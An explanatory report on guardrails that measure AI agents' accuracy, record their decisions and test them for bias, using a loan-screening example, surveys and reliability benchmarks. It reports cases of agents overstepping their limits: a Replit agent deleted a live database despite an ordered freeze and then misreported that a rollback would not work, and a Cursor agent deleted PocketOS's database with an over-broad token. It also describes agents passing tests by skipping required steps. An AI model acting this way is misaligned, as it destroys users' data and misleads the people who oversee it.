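# Accuracy, decision tracking and bias mitigation as product guardrails for AI agents

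## What are accuracy, decision-tracking and bias guardrails?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling software tools. Companies use agents to approve refunds, screen job applicants, sort incoming cases and change customer records. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026), a trade-press report, describes a recent example, new features in Amazon's customer-service software. A guardrail is a measurement, record or check that a company builds into an agent product to keep the agent's decisions within set limits.

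Accuracy guardrails measure how often the agent decides correctly. Decision-tracking guardrails record what the agent did on each case and what information it had. Bias guardrails are meant to detect and reduce demographic bias, which is a difference in decisions that follows race, sex, age or a similar trait rather than the merits of the case. Job applicants have sued over screening software, alleging this kind of bias.

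### How an agent differs from a chatbot and a scoring model

Lenders automated decisions long before language models existed. A conventional credit-scoring model takes a fixed list of fields, such as income, debts and missed payments, and returns one number. The same values always give the same number, and nothing happens to the applicant until a person or another program acts on the score. A chatbot can process open-ended language, but its output is still text, and wrong text does harm only when somebody relies on it.

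An agent works through a case in steps, choosing each step based on the result of the last one. A tool call is a request from the agent to outside software, such as a database query or a payment. A trajectory is the full sequence of steps on one case, ending in the decision. Errors accumulate over a trajectory. If an agent must get five steps right and has a 98% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, it gets the whole case right only about 90% of the time (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904).

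Whether a 90% success rate is good enough depends on what happens to the output. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) judge that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work before anything takes effect. The same agent may be unacceptable, in their view, where its output is the final action.

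Agents also vary from run to run. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of tasks, one of general research problems and one of simulated customer service, and ran every task five times. Where a model allowed it, they set its "temperature", the control for deliberate randomness in word choice, to zero. Even so, agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. They point to computer arithmetic, which rounds slightly differently depending on the order of operations, and that order can shift with the number of other requests the server is handling. Across runs, the agents tended to choose similar kinds of action but in a different order. This complicates a compliance audit because an auditor cannot assume that two identical applications went through the same checks in the same sequence.

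An agent's tool calls also have real-world effects, such as taking money from an account or cancelling a booking. In the customer-service tests, the newest models broke the rules far less often than older ones, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation for every model.

### One loan application, step by step

Suppose a bank uses an agent to pre-screen personal loan applications. The agent can advance an application to the bank's normal approval process, decline it, or refer it to a loan officer. Under the bank's policy, the agent should refer an application if verified income differs from stated income by more than 20% of the stated figure, because a person needs to find out why. Otherwise, it should decline the application if total monthly debt repayments, including the new loan, are more than 40% of verified income, and advance it if they aren't.

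Dana Reed applies for a loan that would cost $400 a month and states an income of $4,000 a month.

1. The agent reads the application and picks out the two figures.
2. It calls the credit-file tool, which returns existing repayments of $880 a month and no missed payments.
3. It calls the income-check tool, which returns average pay deposits of $3,100 a month over the past six months.
4. It compares the incomes. The gap is $900, or 22.5% of what Reed stated, so the agent refers the case and attaches a short note for the loan officer.

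Small departures from this trajectory can change the outcome. If the agent skips the income check and trusts the form, repayments of $1,280 come to 32% of income, and it advances Reed. If it runs the check but overlooks the rule about the gap, the same repayments come to 41% of $3,100, and it declines Reed. The agent could give a fluent explanation for either mistake. It could also make the right decision, to refer Reed, for a bad reason, such as the income-check tool timing out.

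### What each guardrail depends on

To score the agent on Reed's case, the bank needs a reference answer, the decision it accepts as correct. Under the policy, that answer is "refer". The bank also needs to know what the agent decided, so measuring accuracy depends on a record. A log of decisions is enough to count errors, but to find their cause the bank needs a trace, the stored record of the trajectory. A trace consists of timed entries called spans, one for each model call or tool call. If the agent wrongly advanced Reed, the log would show only "advance". The trace would show a credit-file call but no income-check call, so an engineer could start by investigating the missing check.

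The software around the model has to write the trace while the agent runs, because asking the agent afterwards what it did produces more generated text, which may not match what happened.

A bias test needs both the records and the reference answers. Suppose the records show that the agent advanced 60% of men's applications and 45% of women's. This gap deserves attention, but the bank cannot tell from these figures alone whether it follows sex or differences in income and debt. With reference answers, the bank can look only at applicants whom its policy would advance. If the agent advanced 95% of the men in that group and 80% of the women, differences in merit under the policy no longer explain the result. The bank can also submit Reed's file a second time under a man's name. This can reveal a difference without a reference answer, provided the bank has ruled out ordinary run-to-run variation,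 but the bank still needs the reference answer to know which of the two decisions to correct.

The standard used to judge accuracy can be biased. Paul (2026), in *The AI Governance Handbook*, describes a 2019 study in *Science* of an algorithm that American health systems used to decide which patients needed extra care. The algorithm used health spending as a measure of health need. Black patients had historically spent about $1,800 a year less than equally sick white patients, so the algorithm rated them healthier than they were. Such an algorithm can look accurate when scored against spending, even though it fails when scored against illness. The bank would repeat the mistake if it used its loan officers' past decisions as reference answers without examining them, because an agent that reproduced the officers' prejudices would then earn a high accuracy score.

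### Three failures

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to Air Canada's page on bereavement travel, which excluded claims made after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied for the refund, but did not get it.

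British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay $812.02 in damages, interest and fees. The sum is small, but PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) still treated the ruling as the point when companies' legal exposure for chatbot statements became clear.

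The chatbot only wrote text, so it was not an agent, but its error was clearly a failure of accuracy. The error was probably easy to catch, because the chatbot's answer could have been checked against the airline's own web page. Records also mattered. Rivers quoted the chatbot from a screenshot Moffatt supplied, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. The airline also offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure.

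Replit sells a platform on which people build software by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was nine days into building an app this way when the agent deleted the live database. SaaStr reported losing 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, with eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and SaaStr found no way to enforce it in Replit's software. The preview and live versions of the app also shared a database, which SaaStr admits it had not realised.

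When Lemkin questioned the agent, it correctly replied that it had run commands without permission and against explicit instructions. Fortune (2025) quoted one line of its reply, "I destroyed months of work in seconds." The agent also wrongly stated that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the database, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data manually. SaaStr's account treats the false statement as a lie. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, told TechTarget that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". His explanation seems likelier for the rollback claim, since a language model without the relevant documents will often generate a confident answer anyway. In either case, the agent's statement was poor evidence about the state of the database. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged it had he known this.

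*An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports a similar deletion in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, encountered a mismatch in login credentials during a routine task and deleted the company's database to fix it. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said the deletion took nine seconds and the agent did not ask for confirmation. The outage lasted more than 30 hours. Again, the agent wrote an explanation when asked, listing the safety rules it had broken.

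Railway, which hosted the database, published its own account without naming the customer. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab traced the deletion to an access token, a kind of stored key, that the agent had found on the user's machine. The token gave access to the customer's entire account, although Railway also offered tokens with narrower access. Deletions made on Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours, but the agent used a programming interface that deleted data immediately. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to that interface.

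Access limits would have prevented both deletions, while accuracy scores on routine tasks might well have shown no sign of either risk. Software vendors often call these limits guardrails too, and an agent that can delete things needs them. They do little for the bank, because its agent's job requires permission to advance people, and that permission also lets it advance Reed wrongly. The bank can find such errors only by recording the agent's decisions and checking them.

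### Who controls what

At least four companies had some control over the PocketOS deletion. Anthropic trained the model, and Cursor built the agent around it. Railway determined what the token could do and how fast a deletion took effect. PocketOS, the deployer (the organisation that puts an agent to work), had the token on one of its machines. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's process for issuing tokens did not make the right choice obvious. Crane blamed the industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it builds safeguards for those connections.

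Control over the loan agent would be split in a similar way. The model developer decides how to train the model and when to replace it with a new version. It can test the model for bias in general, but it has never seen the bank's policy or applicants. The platform seller connects the model to the credit-file and income-check tools, and its software determines which steps are recorded and whether the bank can export the record. The bank, as deployer, writes the instructions and the lending policy and chooses which decisions the agent may take alone. Only the bank can say what the right decision on Reed was, and only it later learns whether the borrowers it accepted repaid.

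The reference answers have to come from the bank, while the traces depend on the seller's software. Testing the bank's own decisions for bias requires both the answers and the traces. It also requires advance notice of model changes from the developer, because accuracy and bias figures for the old version may not hold for the new one.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has published guidance on this division, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. According to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*, the framework keeps deployers accountable for what their agents decide and do, and asks them to consider how to allocate responsibility among their own teams and with the other companies in the chain. For the bank, much of that allocation depends on its contract with the platform seller, which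 covers who stores the traces, for how long, and how much notice the bank gets before a new model starts reading its applications.

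## What do companies build and check today?

Most of the agents that companies run take only a few steps before a person gets involved, and people still do most of the checking. The most detailed evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with the teams behind 20 agents and a survey of 306 people who build agents, both conducted between April and November 2025. Its main survey figures cover only the 86 responses about agents that already had real users, in full operation or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so the figures are often based on far fewer than 86 answers.

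### Short procedures, with people close by

Sixty respondents reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes. For 68% it was at most ten, and for 47% fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 case studies, engineers had fixed the order of the steps and let the agent make choices only within each step. One agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity, and then identifies risks. The bank's loan agent, which has two lookups and a written rule, would fit this group.

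Fourteen of the 20 teams used a model without training it further. They shaped its behaviour through written instructions and the software around it, partly because a team that retrains a model has to do so again when the developer releases a new version. Even without retraining, an upgrade can break an agent that engineers have tuned to the older model, so at least one team kept older models running alongside newer ones.

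Many teams also limited what their agents could access or change. Six of the interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access, and three confined them to a sandbox, an isolated copy of the live system. Some released agents to their own employees first, because mistakes did less harm there and colleagues could correct them. Among the surveyed agents, 52% mainly served employees and 40% mainly served customers.

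These arrangements work because someone checks the output before it has consequences. But nobody rechecks the applications the loan agent declines, so it could wrongly decline people for months without anyone noticing, unless the bank had staff review a sample of declined applications.

### How teams check accuracy

Thirty-one respondents described how they evaluate their agents, and they could name more than one method. Of these, 74% relied on people (experts, operators or users) to check outputs, 52% used an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades an agent's work, and 42% used fixed rules. The lead of people over rules is large enough to be credible in a sample this small, but LLM judges led rules by only 16 respondents to 13, which is too narrow a gap to support Pan and colleagues' statement that both "far exceed" rules. Even if the 31 were a random sample, the true share relying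 on people could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 86%.

Every interviewed team that used an LLM judge also had people review outputs. Typically, the judge gave each output a confidence score, and the team sent experts the low-scoring outputs and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Without that sample, no one would review the outputs that the judge graded confidently but wrongly.

Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with reference answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, which give different users different versions of the agent and compare the results. These methods suit a coding assistant better than a loan agent, because applicants the agent wrongly advances have no reason to complain, and those it wrongly declines may not know the decision was wrong.

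The teams without benchmarks had practical reasons. Regulated industries have little public data to build a benchmark from, and two teams spent months collecting and labelling their own data. Companies that customise an agent for each client would need a new test set for each one. Feedback can also arrive late. The team behind the insurance agent learned of some errors only through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. The bank would wait longer, since a loan can take years to go bad. The bank also never finds out whether the people it declined would have repaid.

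Five teams built benchmarks, one from scratch with answers labelled by experts and four from existing material such as logs, test cases and support tickets. The bank could build one from past applications, once it had checked its officers' decisions for prejudice.

Only 39% of respondents had compared their agent with the software or people it replaced. Without that comparison, the bank could report that its agent gets 90% of cases right and still not know whether its loan officers had done better.

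Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is limited. They found interviewees through their professional networks and at events for agent engineers, and most of the teams were in the Americas. They advertised the survey at similar events, in an online course and on social media. Company policy determined who was allowed to talk. They ask readers to treat the results as evidence of how practitioners work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Recruiting this way probably favours teams that take engineering seriously, which makes the missing benchmarks more striking.

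### Companies record more than they grade

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a larger survey from the same period, covered 1,340 people between 18 November and 2 December 2025. About 89% said their organisation had some form of observability, a loose term for any tooling that lets people see what an agent did. Far fewer graded the agent's work, with 52.4% running offline tests on stored cases and 37.3% running online tests, which score live traffic. Among organisations with agents in production, 44.8% ran online tests, but 22.8% did no evaluation.

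Sixty-two percent could inspect individual steps and tool calls, the detail that would expose a skipped income check. That figure is more useful than the share with "some form of observability", because that phrase can mean very little.

LangChain sells LangSmith, a product for observing and evaluating agents, and promotes it on the same page as the results, so it has an interest in presenting observability as standard practice and evaluation as the next thing to buy. The reported gap between observability and evaluation is still believable, because an engineer who knows nothing about lending can turn on recording once for every case, but grading requires reference answers from someone who knows lending.

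The overall levels are less reliable than the gap. In LangChain's survey, 63% of respondents worked in technology, about half worked at companies with fewer than 100 people, and about 57% had agents in production. In Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025*, another software vendor's survey, 95 of 1,837 respondents, or about 5%, had agents in production. Differences in who answered, and perhaps in what they counted as an agent, can apparently change this figure about tenfold.

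### Newer surveys

In 2026 agents gained more power to change data, while evaluation stayed informal. *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) reports a survey of 1,048 people that the investment firm Amplify ran with two software companies, Notion and Vercel. Among respondents building with agents, the share whose agents could change data in other systems rose from 52% to 89% in a year. Respondents named evaluation more often than any other problem with their tools. Their most common evaluation method was "vibe review", in which somebody reads some outputs and decides whether they seem all right. The loan agent's notes could pass such a review even if the agent had not checked any applicant's income.

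Formal tests before launch also miss failures. VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveyed 140 of its readers and panel members in August 2026. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 61% of respondents whose organisations test before launch had seen an agent or other language-model feature pass and then fail in front of customers within the past year. This suggests that passing a test is weak grounds for leaving an agent unmonitored, but the figure counts organisations with at least one such failure, so it doesn't show how often tested agents fail.

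The same respondents were warier of automation than those surveyed in July. Among organisations that deploy autonomous agents, 42% expected to keep human approval for changes to live software, up from 20%. Part of the rise probably reflects who responded, because separate, self-selected groups answered the two surveys and practice rarely shifts that far in a month. But Plumb also found a rise when comparing only people with the final say over AI purchases.

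Splunk, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 2,050 IT and engineering staff in ten countries. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, reports that 62% frequently used agents to work out why systems had failed. While 56% could not measure the quality of the agents' output, 58% said they could reliably catch a hallucination, meaning an answer the model had made up. If Splunk put both questions to everyone, at least 14% of respondents claimed to catch hallucinations reliably but could not measure output quality. Splunk benefits from a finding that companies lack measurement, but respondents also had good reason to overrate their ability to catch hallucinations. In the same survey, 38% said their organisation had not decided which team was responsible for a misbehaving agent.

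### What the platforms supply

Commercial platforms for building agents include many of these tools, though the customer often has to turn them on or set them up. Salesforce's Agentforce, a platform for customer-service and other business agents, is a well-documented example.

Salesforce's *Test Agentforce in 5 steps* announced that customers would automatically get Testing Center, its tool for testing agents before launch, in their sandboxes from January 2025. The tool can generate hundreds of made-up customer requests and run them in parallel, but the bank still has to supply the expected result for each one. Salesforce's *Use Test Results to Improve Your Agent* describes a coherence test that needs no expected result. It checks only that a response is clear and grammatical, so a well-written letter wrongly declining Reed's application would pass.

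Salesforce begins collecting agent monitoring data only when the customer turns on session tracing and two related settings, according to its *Get Started with Agent Monitoring*. The customer must also install separate analytics apps. Yet De Leon writes in *What Are AI Guardrails?*, a Salesforce marketing page, that permissions and audit trails "travel with the platform". A bank that relied on that page and never turned on the settings could have no session trace of the case when Reed complained.

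Cost was another obstacle until 2026, when Salesforce stopped charging customers extra for the data that standard monitoring uses, a change it announced in *Your Agents Are Getting More Capable. Is Your Observability Tooling Keeping Up?* Exporting traces is still awkward because the interface described in Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* returns one session per request, and only if the session started within the previous 72 hours. The bank could write a program to copy every trace as it appears. If it waited for a complaint, it would probably have to search for the trace inside Salesforce's data store.

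Salesforce long measured accuracy in live use through indirect signs such as deflection, the share of cases the agent closes without passing them to staff. The company now admits that a customer typing "thank you" might have counted as a deflection whether or not the agent had solved the problem. In the 2026 version, an LLM judge instead evaluates the whole session, following instructions that the business using the agent can edit. This is a real improvement for a service desk, but it helps with the loan agent only if the bank writes its policy into those instructions and the judge has access to the figures from the credit file and the income check.

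Microsoft's Copilot Studio leaves similar work to the customer. Microsoft says the people who build an agent create the test set, choose the test methods and define success. Ready-made methods include checking for keywords and comparing the meaning of two answers. Microsoft's *Custom graders in Copilot Studio* explains how a customer can add a grader by describing the required behaviour in plain language and specifying which outcomes pass or fail. The bank could write a grader that fails any response that advances an applicant whose stated and verified incomes differ by more than 20%.

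Other sellers follow the same pattern. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, including 13 business platforms from companies such as Google, IBM and ServiceNow. Seven of the 13 described guardrails customers could set up, but no sandboxing or other containment. HubSpot's platform required human approval of an agent's actions by default, although agents that start automatically could run without it. The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information on each platform and found nothing public for 69 of the 104 entries.

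### What the AI labs publish

Developers publish the results of accuracy and bias tests in system cards, documents that describe how they evaluated a model or product before release. Most system cards cover a model, not the agent built on it. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues reviewed, only four had their own card: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For 25 of the 30, they found no published results from internal safety tests, and for 23 they found no information about outside testing. The labs have released newer models since the review, so more agents may now have their own cards.

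The labs' cards concentrate on catastrophic risks, misuse and how far a system can act on its own, but they also cover accuracy and bias. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Agent for hallucinations and fairness, as well as for whether it could be tricked into breaking its rules or could help with weapons or hacking. In their account of the ChatGPT Agent card, Staufer and colleagues do not say whether the fairness tests graded the agent's actions or only its text. The distinction is important for the bank because a model could answer written questions about men and women without stereotyping and still run the income check more often on women when working through loan files.

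### Bias is the least developed guardrail

On Salesforce's marketing page, De Leon describes an agent that gives lower priority to some groups of customers because of patterns in its training data, and promises that "continuous monitoring" will reveal and correct this. The page then lists features including data masking, toxicity detection, audit logs and access controls, but none of them compares how an agent treats different groups. Salesforce's training material also lacks such a comparison among its monitoring measures, which range from error rates to how often callers interrupt a voice agent.

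Salesforce's *In a World of AI Agents, Who's Accountable for Mistakes?* includes bias in the toxicity score, which rates whether a piece of text is biased or hateful. The score can catch an insult but not an agent that declines more women than men, because each rejection letter is harmless by itself and the bias appears only when somebody compares decisions across many cases. Salesforce also recommends regular bias evaluations but leaves the customer to run them. The bank could build a dashboard of approval rates by sex if it has the data, but Salesforce charges for new dashboards and for bringing in outside data.

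Builders also give bias little priority. When Pan and colleagues asked respondents to rank five groups of challenges, 38% of the 29 who answered put technical performance, which includes reliability, first. Only one person (3%) chose the group containing bias, explainability and accountability. A low rank does not mean that respondents think bias is unimportant, and many of the agents in the study write code or analyse chemicals, where demographic bias hardly arises. Still, LangChain published figures for tracing, offline tests, online tests and human review, but none for bias testing.

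Companies publish some results from live use, but these are harder to judge. Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, looked at agents in banks, utilities, manufacturers and retailers, and warned that most published results come from vendors or the companies themselves. In one of Lorica's examples, which is close to the loan agent, DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, and people are responsible for the final analysis. The index by Staufer and colleagues covers what developers disclose, so error rates published by a deployer would not appear in it. Interviewed teams most often measured productivity by the time taken to finish a task, and the loan agent could improve on that by skipping the income check.

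## How is an agent's accuracy tested before launch?

Before launch, a company can run its agent on cases with known correct outcomes and count how many it gets right. The score depends on whether the company checks only the decision, checks what the agent changed in the database, or also requires certain steps along the way. For example, an agent that skips an income check will often pass unless the test covers its steps.

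### Scoring a decision

The simplest method compares the agent's decision with a reference answer. For Dana Reed, that answer is "refer". The bank could prepare these answers by having two loan officers decide each test case separately and then discuss their disagreements. Some disagreements will come from an officer's mistake, but others will show that the policy is unclear, for example on whether overtime counts as income. The bank needs to settle those questions before it can call the agent's answer wrong.

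A reference answer covers what the agent decided but not what it did next. The agent could decide to refer Reed and then attach the referral to another customer's file. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents' actions in simulated customer service at an airline and an online shop. A language model plays a customer who wants, say, an earlier flight, while the agent has a written policy and tools that can change bookings. When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the state it should be in. The comparison is fast, and nobody has to judge the agent's wording.

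But an agent can reach the right final state without doing the job properly. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass without asking the customer to confirm a change, even where the policy requires it. It can also pass by doing nothing. *Veritas* (2026), a study of the software that grades agents, identifies 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, in which the correct solution changes nothing in the database. If the right response is to refuse a refund, an agent that refuses and an agent that never starts work both leave the database unchanged, so both pass. The bank would have this problem if referred applications stayed in the queue, and could fix it by giving referrals their own status in the database.

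Agents can also do the requested task correctly and then do something extra. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a benchmark of 201 tasks designed to catch this. In one, a user asks the agent to move a review meeting to 11 a.m., and the agent fails if it sends unrequested new invitations to attendees from outside the company. The loan agent would make a similar mistake if it referred Reed correctly but also emailed her employer to ask about her pay. A check of the loan database would not show the email.

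Skipped steps are harder to find, because they may not change the result. Suppose Lee Grant applies for the same loan as Reed, with the same debts and the same stated income of $4,000, but Grant's verified income is $3,900. That is only 2.5% below the stated income, and repayments of $1,280 come to 33% of verified income, so the agent should advance Grant. An agent that skips the income check and uses the stated income calculates 32% and also advances Grant. Its decision matches the reference answer and the database is correct, even though skipping the same check would wrongly advance Reed.

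This shortcut could go unnoticed even in a large test. If 170 of 200 test applicants stated their incomes accurately enough to lead to the right decision, an agent that never checked income would score 85%. The agent would be ignoring a rule completely, but the bank might think it was only slightly weak.

To catch this, the bank has to score the trajectory as well. *T1-Bench* (2026) applies this method strictly: an agent passes only if it makes every expected tool call with every expected parameter, and the tools' outputs match exactly. Unnecessary calls do not by themselves cause a failure. Such a strict rule would be unfair in many jobs because it fails an agent that gets the right result by another legitimate route. The bank could require both lookups but allow them in any order.

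Missed steps are common enough to justify this work. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts customer-service tests to Southeast Asian languages, counts agents' errors on airline tasks in five languages. "Missed required action" was among the three most common types of error in all five.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the loan agent gets 180 of 200 test cases right. Its score is 90%, but another 200 applications would probably give a slightly different score. The standard error, which measures this variation, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of cases. Here it is √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or about 2.1 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of error, about ±4 points, so the agent's true accuracy could plausibly be from 86% to 94%.

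The bank would need 800 cases to halve that margin. Scores on parts of the test would have much wider margins. If 30 of the 200 applicants should be referred and the agent refers 27 of them, its score on referrals is also 90%, but with a margin of about 11 points.

Small improvements are hard to confirm for the same reason. If a new version of the agent scores 93% on a different set of 200 applications, the margin of error on the three-point difference is about 5.5 points, so the new version may be no better. Running both versions on the same applications gives a more precise comparison, because the bank can focus on the cases where they disagree.

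These calculations assume that the cases are independent. *Task Success Is Not Enough* produced its 201 tasks from 47 templates by changing names, wording and other details. It calculates uncertainty from the templates rather than the individual tasks, because tasks that share a template tend to succeed or fail together. If the bank wrote 20 scenarios and had a language model produce ten variants of each, it would have 200 files. In the worst case, the bank would learn no more from these than from the 20 scenarios, and the margin of error at 90% accuracy would be 13 points.

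### Running the same case several times

Running each case once gives an incomplete measure of an agent's accuracy, because results vary from run to run. When a case is run k times, pass@k is the chance that at least one run succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. pass@k suits work where someone can recognise a successful attempt, such as code that has to pass a set of tests. The bank can't tell which run on Reed's case succeeded without already knowing the right decision. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for agents that have to work every time.

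To estimate either one, the bank runs each case n times, where n is at least k, and counts the successes, c. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, the estimates for one case are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

For each case, the pass^k formula gives the share of possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. The bank then averages each estimate over all its cases.

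Suppose the agent gets Reed's case right in four runs out of five, and the bank wants to estimate pass^4, the chance of getting four runs in a row right. There are five ways to choose four runs, and only one leaves out the failure, so the estimate is 1/5, or 0.20. For an agent with an 80% chance of success on each run, the true value is 0.8⁴, or 0.41, and the estimate matches this on average. Such an agent gets all five runs right 33% of the time, for an estimate of 1.00, and exactly four right 41% of the time, for an estimate of 0.20. With fewer than four successes, the estimate is zero. The average of these is 0.41. Because the estimate for any one case is very rough, only the average over many cases is worth reporting.

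Two agents with the same accuracy can have very different values of pass^k. For example, Agent A is always right on 80% of cases and always wrong on the rest. Agent B has an independent 80% chance of being right on each attempt at any case.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@4 | 0.80 | 0.998 |
| pass^4 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| pass^8 | 0.80 | 0.17 |

The two agents in this table would make about the same number of errors, because each applicant normally gets one decision and either agent would get about 20% of applicants wrong. But the bank can respond differently to each agent's errors. If Agent A's errors all involve self-employed applicants, the bank can find the pattern and send those applications to a loan officer. Until it does, self-employed applicants will get the wrong decision however often they apply.

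Agent B's errors have no pattern. If two people submitted identical applications, Agent B would get one right and the other wrong about a third of the time, which would be hard to defend to either of them. However, the bank could run Agent B five times on each application and take the majority decision, which would be right at least 94% of the time, while doing the same with Agent A would not help.

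Real agents fall between Agent A and Agent B. In 2024, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded on fewer than half of their tasks, with a pass^8 below 25% in the online shop. Newer models do much better on average but still vary from run to run. *E-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-step changes to data in software products, with no partial credit. The best model tested, Kimi-K3, succeeded in 73.8% of runs. It succeeded in at least one of three runs on 87.6% of tasks, but in all three on only 58.8%. It would have succeeded in all three on about 74% of tasks if it had behaved like Agent A, and on about 40% if it had behaved like Agent B. So it consistently failed some tasks and succeeded only some of the time on many others.

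### Twelve measures of reliability

Repeating a case exactly tests only one kind of variation. In live use, customers word their requests differently, tools fail and data formats change. Rabanser and colleagues defined twelve metrics to cover these, grouped into four dimensions drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | What its metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, follow the same order and cost about the same |
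| Robustness | How far accuracy falls when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request |
| Predictability | Calibration, confidence separation, and a Brier score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

One study tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers gave them 165 questions from GAIA, a collection of research questions with short reference answers, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They ran every task five times and also had GPT-4o reword each request in five ways, with the typos and abbreviations of ordinary users. They made tool calls fail at random, starting from a 20% chance of a fault on each call, and changed the names and formats of data fields. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

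Their formula for outcome consistency averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if every run has the same result, 0.36 if one run in five differs, and 0 if the runs split evenly. Because repeated failure counts as consistent, Agent A would score 1.00 despite getting 20% of its cases wrong.

An earlier version of the paper used a faulty consistency formula. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, the formula overestimated variation and gave zero to every task whose runs were not unanimous. Consistency figures copied from that version are therefore too low. A smaller problem with the new formula is that it scores inconsistent agents too high when there are few runs. Agent B's true score is 0.36, but with five runs the formula would give it about 0.49 on average. The bank should compare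 only agents that it has run the same number of times.

Prompt robustness is the agent's accuracy on reworded requests divided by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. If the loan agent scored 90% on the original applications and 81% on reworded ones, its prompt robustness would be 0.90. This ratio can miss changes that cancel out. If rewording corrected ten wrong decisions and made ten correct ones wrong, the score would still be 1.00, so the bank should also count how many decisions changed.

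To calculate the calibration score, Rabanser and colleagues sort tasks into bins by stated confidence and compare confidence with accuracy in each:

Calibration score = 1 − Σ (n/N) × |a − c|

The sum runs over the bins, where n is the number of tasks in a bin, a is the share of those tasks the agent got right, c is its average confidence on them, and N is the total number of tasks. Suppose the loan agent decides 100 cases with 95% confidence and gets 85 right, and decides another 100 with 70% confidence and gets 65 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, and each bin holds half the cases, so the score is 1 − 0.075, or 0.925.

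Good calibration is not enough to identify which decisions are wrong. An agent that reports 80% confidence in every decision and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but the bank could not use that confidence to choose which applications a person should review.

### What the tests found

The most reliable agent on Princeton's dashboard scored 0.83 for outcome consistency. With five runs per task, that means between 18% and 27% of tasks had mixed results. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, which produces more variation between runs. This gives the bank a reason to test a cheaper model before assuming it needs the largest.

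Agents handled broken tools better than reworded requests. On the dashboard, eight of the 15 lost essentially no accuracy when tools failed, but none matched its original accuracy on reworded requests, where scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. Rewording reduced accuracy less on the airline tasks than on GAIA, probably because a customer-service agent has only a few tools to choose from, so a slight misreading can lead to fewer wrong actions. The loan agent, with two lookups and three possible decisions, is more like the airline agents.

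Calibration has improved, especially in Anthropic's Claude models, although most agents remained badly overconfident on the airline tasks. Confidence separation rose on the airline tasks but stagnated on GAIA, where some recent models did worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on the dashboard got 80% of tasks right but scored only 0.54 for confidence separation, compared with 0.5 for chance.

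Most of the agents' rule violations were of low or moderate severity. An LLM judge made these assessments from the traces, so they include the judge's errors. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide rare disasters. They would treat any decline in safety as a separate reason not to launch, which is sensible for an agent that moves money.

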